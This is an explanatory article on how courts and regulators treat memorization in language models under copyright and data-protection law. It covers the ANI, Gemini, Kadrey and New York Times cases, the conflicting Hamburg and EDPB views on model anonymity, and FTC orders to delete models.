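
A chatbot that searches the web can quote an article its model never trained on. The quote looks the same as a memorized passage, but it comes from the context window, so it does not show what the weights retain.

This distinction seems to have helped OpenAI in the Delhi High Court, where the news agency ANI had sued it. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes Justice Amit Bansal's decision as the first in India to consider whether training a language model on copyrighted material infringes copyright. The paper calls the result a narrow escape for OpenAI, and its title suggests that OpenAI escaped because the model's use of ANI's articles was treated as retrieval.

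The evidence was weaker still in the first generative AI case to reach the EU Court of Justice, in which Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. The publisher's example was Gemini's response to a user who asked for a summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the response described a pool 25 meters long, 15 meters wide and 5 meters deep that would hold 1,000 cubic meters of water. The article mentioned no pool, and one of that size would hold 1,875 cubic meters. The user's question had already named the singer, the lake and the dolphins, so Gemini could have written a summary like this without having seen the article.

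In his opinion of November 3, 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the CJEU, recommends that the judges not answer the questions about training. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he reasons that nothing shows that Google trained Gemini's models on the articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's right covers. He adds that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training. But he warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional.

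On retrieval, Szpunar thinks a chatbot may infringe if it bypasses a paywall, or if its answer follows an article's wording so recognizably that the user no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat facts. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation, so the EU's highest court has not decided whether a model's weights can be a copy.

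### How easily the text has to come out

American courts haven't decided whether a model contains a copy of the particular works it memorized, according to Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, although more than a hundred lawsuits about generative AI and copyright are pending. Some judges have rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of everything it trained on, but that doesn't settle the question about memorized works.

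The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. A DVD clearly qualifies, but a model that produces a chapter on one attempt in a thousand is harder to classify, and Lemley and Cooper find little help in the statute or earlier cases. They predict that under current law, courts will most likely look at what the model does in practice and find a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this an unsatisfying policy.

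In Cooper and Grimmelmann's view, memorized text is in the model whether or not it ever comes out, so passages that are hard to extract count too. A rule based on easy extraction could exclude most of what Llama 3.1 70B has memorized of *The Da Vinci Code*, because a user would need more than 100,000 attempts per passage to obtain it. Lemley and Cooper's wording sets no number of attempts, and even 100,000 may be too many to call straightforward.

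The choice of rule makes little difference for the first Harry Potter book, which the same model reproduces easily. Researchers could extract hardly any of *Sandman Slim* from the model, so a court needs evidence about each work.

A rule based on how easily users can extract text also makes safeguards relevant. If a court judges the model by what ordinary users can get from it, a refusal like GPT-4.1's after the first chapter of Harry Potter helps the developer. But if the developer published the weights, anyone could try to train the refusal away, and the same model might then count as a copy.

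American judges have so far used memorization mainly as evidence on other questions. According to Taylor Wessing, the court in *Kadrey v. Meta* treated memorization as a risk that outputs might compete with the books, and found little proof that they did. The later extraction results for Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* agree with that finding.

In the *New York Times* case against OpenAI and Microsoft, each side has measured regurgitation and asked the judge to rule without a trial. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining regurgitation*, gives these figures from the filings of September 2026:

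| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim matches, or 0.00012% |
| Prompts about 710 of the publishers' works | No matches in more than 68,000 outputs |
| The publishers' experts sent over 250 million prompts, some to models the public can't use | Partial matches for fewer than 2.6% of the works, with less than 4.4% of each recovered on average |

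The publishers' own experts calculated about the same rate from the conversations, 0.00011% for the *Times*. These figures measure how often ordinary users receive copied text, which matters for deciding whether ChatGPT replaces a newspaper. They are poor evidence of what the weights retain, because few users ask for old articles and safeguards block some of those requests. The third test is better evidence of retention, but like any extraction test, it establishes only the minimum that the model retains.

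### Personal data and the claim that a model is anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, whether or not it is copied text, so a single word, such as a diagnosis, is enough to give a patient rights under the law. The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous information, so if the hospital's model is anonymous, the patient can't demand that the hospital erase anything from it.

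Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models store no personal data. A model breaks text into tokens and learns relationships between them, and the authority reasoned that neither the tokens nor the relationships carry information about a particular person. It didn't regard a correct personal detail in an output as proof of storage, because the model might have produced it by chance. It also thought extraction attacks could take disproportionate effort. On this view, people have rights over a system's prompts and outputs but not over the model itself, and unlawful training doesn't make it unlawful to use the model later.

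The argument that individual tokens carry no personal information would also mean that a patient file is not personal data, since its individual letters carry none either. The file is personal data because of how the letters are arranged. The objection that a model's output could match a patient's record by chance is stronger, but an auditor can measure how often this happens. Ronaghi and colleagues did so by running their test on similar patients whose notes were not used in training.

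The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position in Opinion 28/2024 that December. It rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous, and told authorities to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if both of these risks are insignificant:

- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, including by estimating probabilities
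- that a user could obtain such data through prompts, intentionally or not

The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model used only inside one hospital therefore needs a different assessment from one that anybody can download.

The developer has to document why it believes the model is anonymous. The board expects records of how it selected and cleaned the training data, what it did to limit identification (such as differential privacy), and how it tested the model. The tests should cover attribute inference, membership inference, regurgitation, and attacks that reconstruct training data. If an authority finds the documents unconvincing, it can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

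In copyright cases the owner normally has to prove copying, but here the developer has to show that something is absent, which is harder. A membership test that barely beats guessing on average is weak evidence of that, and the hospital would have a better case if it tested with canaries that resemble real patients. The opinion sets no numerical limit for an "insignificant" risk, so the hospital would still have to argue that its leakage rate is low enough.

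*LLMs Are Not Databases*, from ICLE, an American law and economics research center, defends a position closer to Hamburg's. It mainly argues that models hold no retrievable records, that verbatim memorization is rare and mostly affects text with many copies, and that a plausible statement about a person may be invented. It therefore holds that the law should regulate what models disclose rather than the weights.

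The point about invention is sound, as the dolphin pool shows, but the point about rarity depends on the denominator. ICLE cites a 2021 experiment on GPT-2 in which researchers confirmed 604 memorized passages among more than 600,000 outputs, or about 0.1%. But as Rijo notes, the researchers checked only 1,800 selected outputs. A third of those were memorized, and nobody knows how many of the rest were. ICLE also describes phone numbers as predictable strings that models reproduce easily. Only the words around a phone number are predictable, so a model that reliably gives the right digits has probably memorized them.

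ICLE's summary of American law is more persuasive. Federal privacy statutes generally regulate what certain organizations do with identifiable information, and none treats model weights as records. HIPAA, the health privacy law, wouldn't normally apply to a company that trains a general model on web text. But it does apply to hospitals and other health care providers, and a hospital could violate it by letting its model disclose a diagnosis to an outsider, whatever the legal status of the weights.

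### Orders to erase

Regulators have ordered companies to destroy whole models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 it required something similar of WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data. The orders were based on how the companies had obtained the data, so the commission didn't need to show that any photo or record was recoverable from the weights. Neither company had to remove one person's data while keeping the model.

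The European board's opinion also allows an authority that finds unlawful training to order the developer to erase the data concerned or, if that isn't possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. Such an order could force the developer of a large general model to repeat the entire training run, while the hospital would lose only its fine-tuned add-on.
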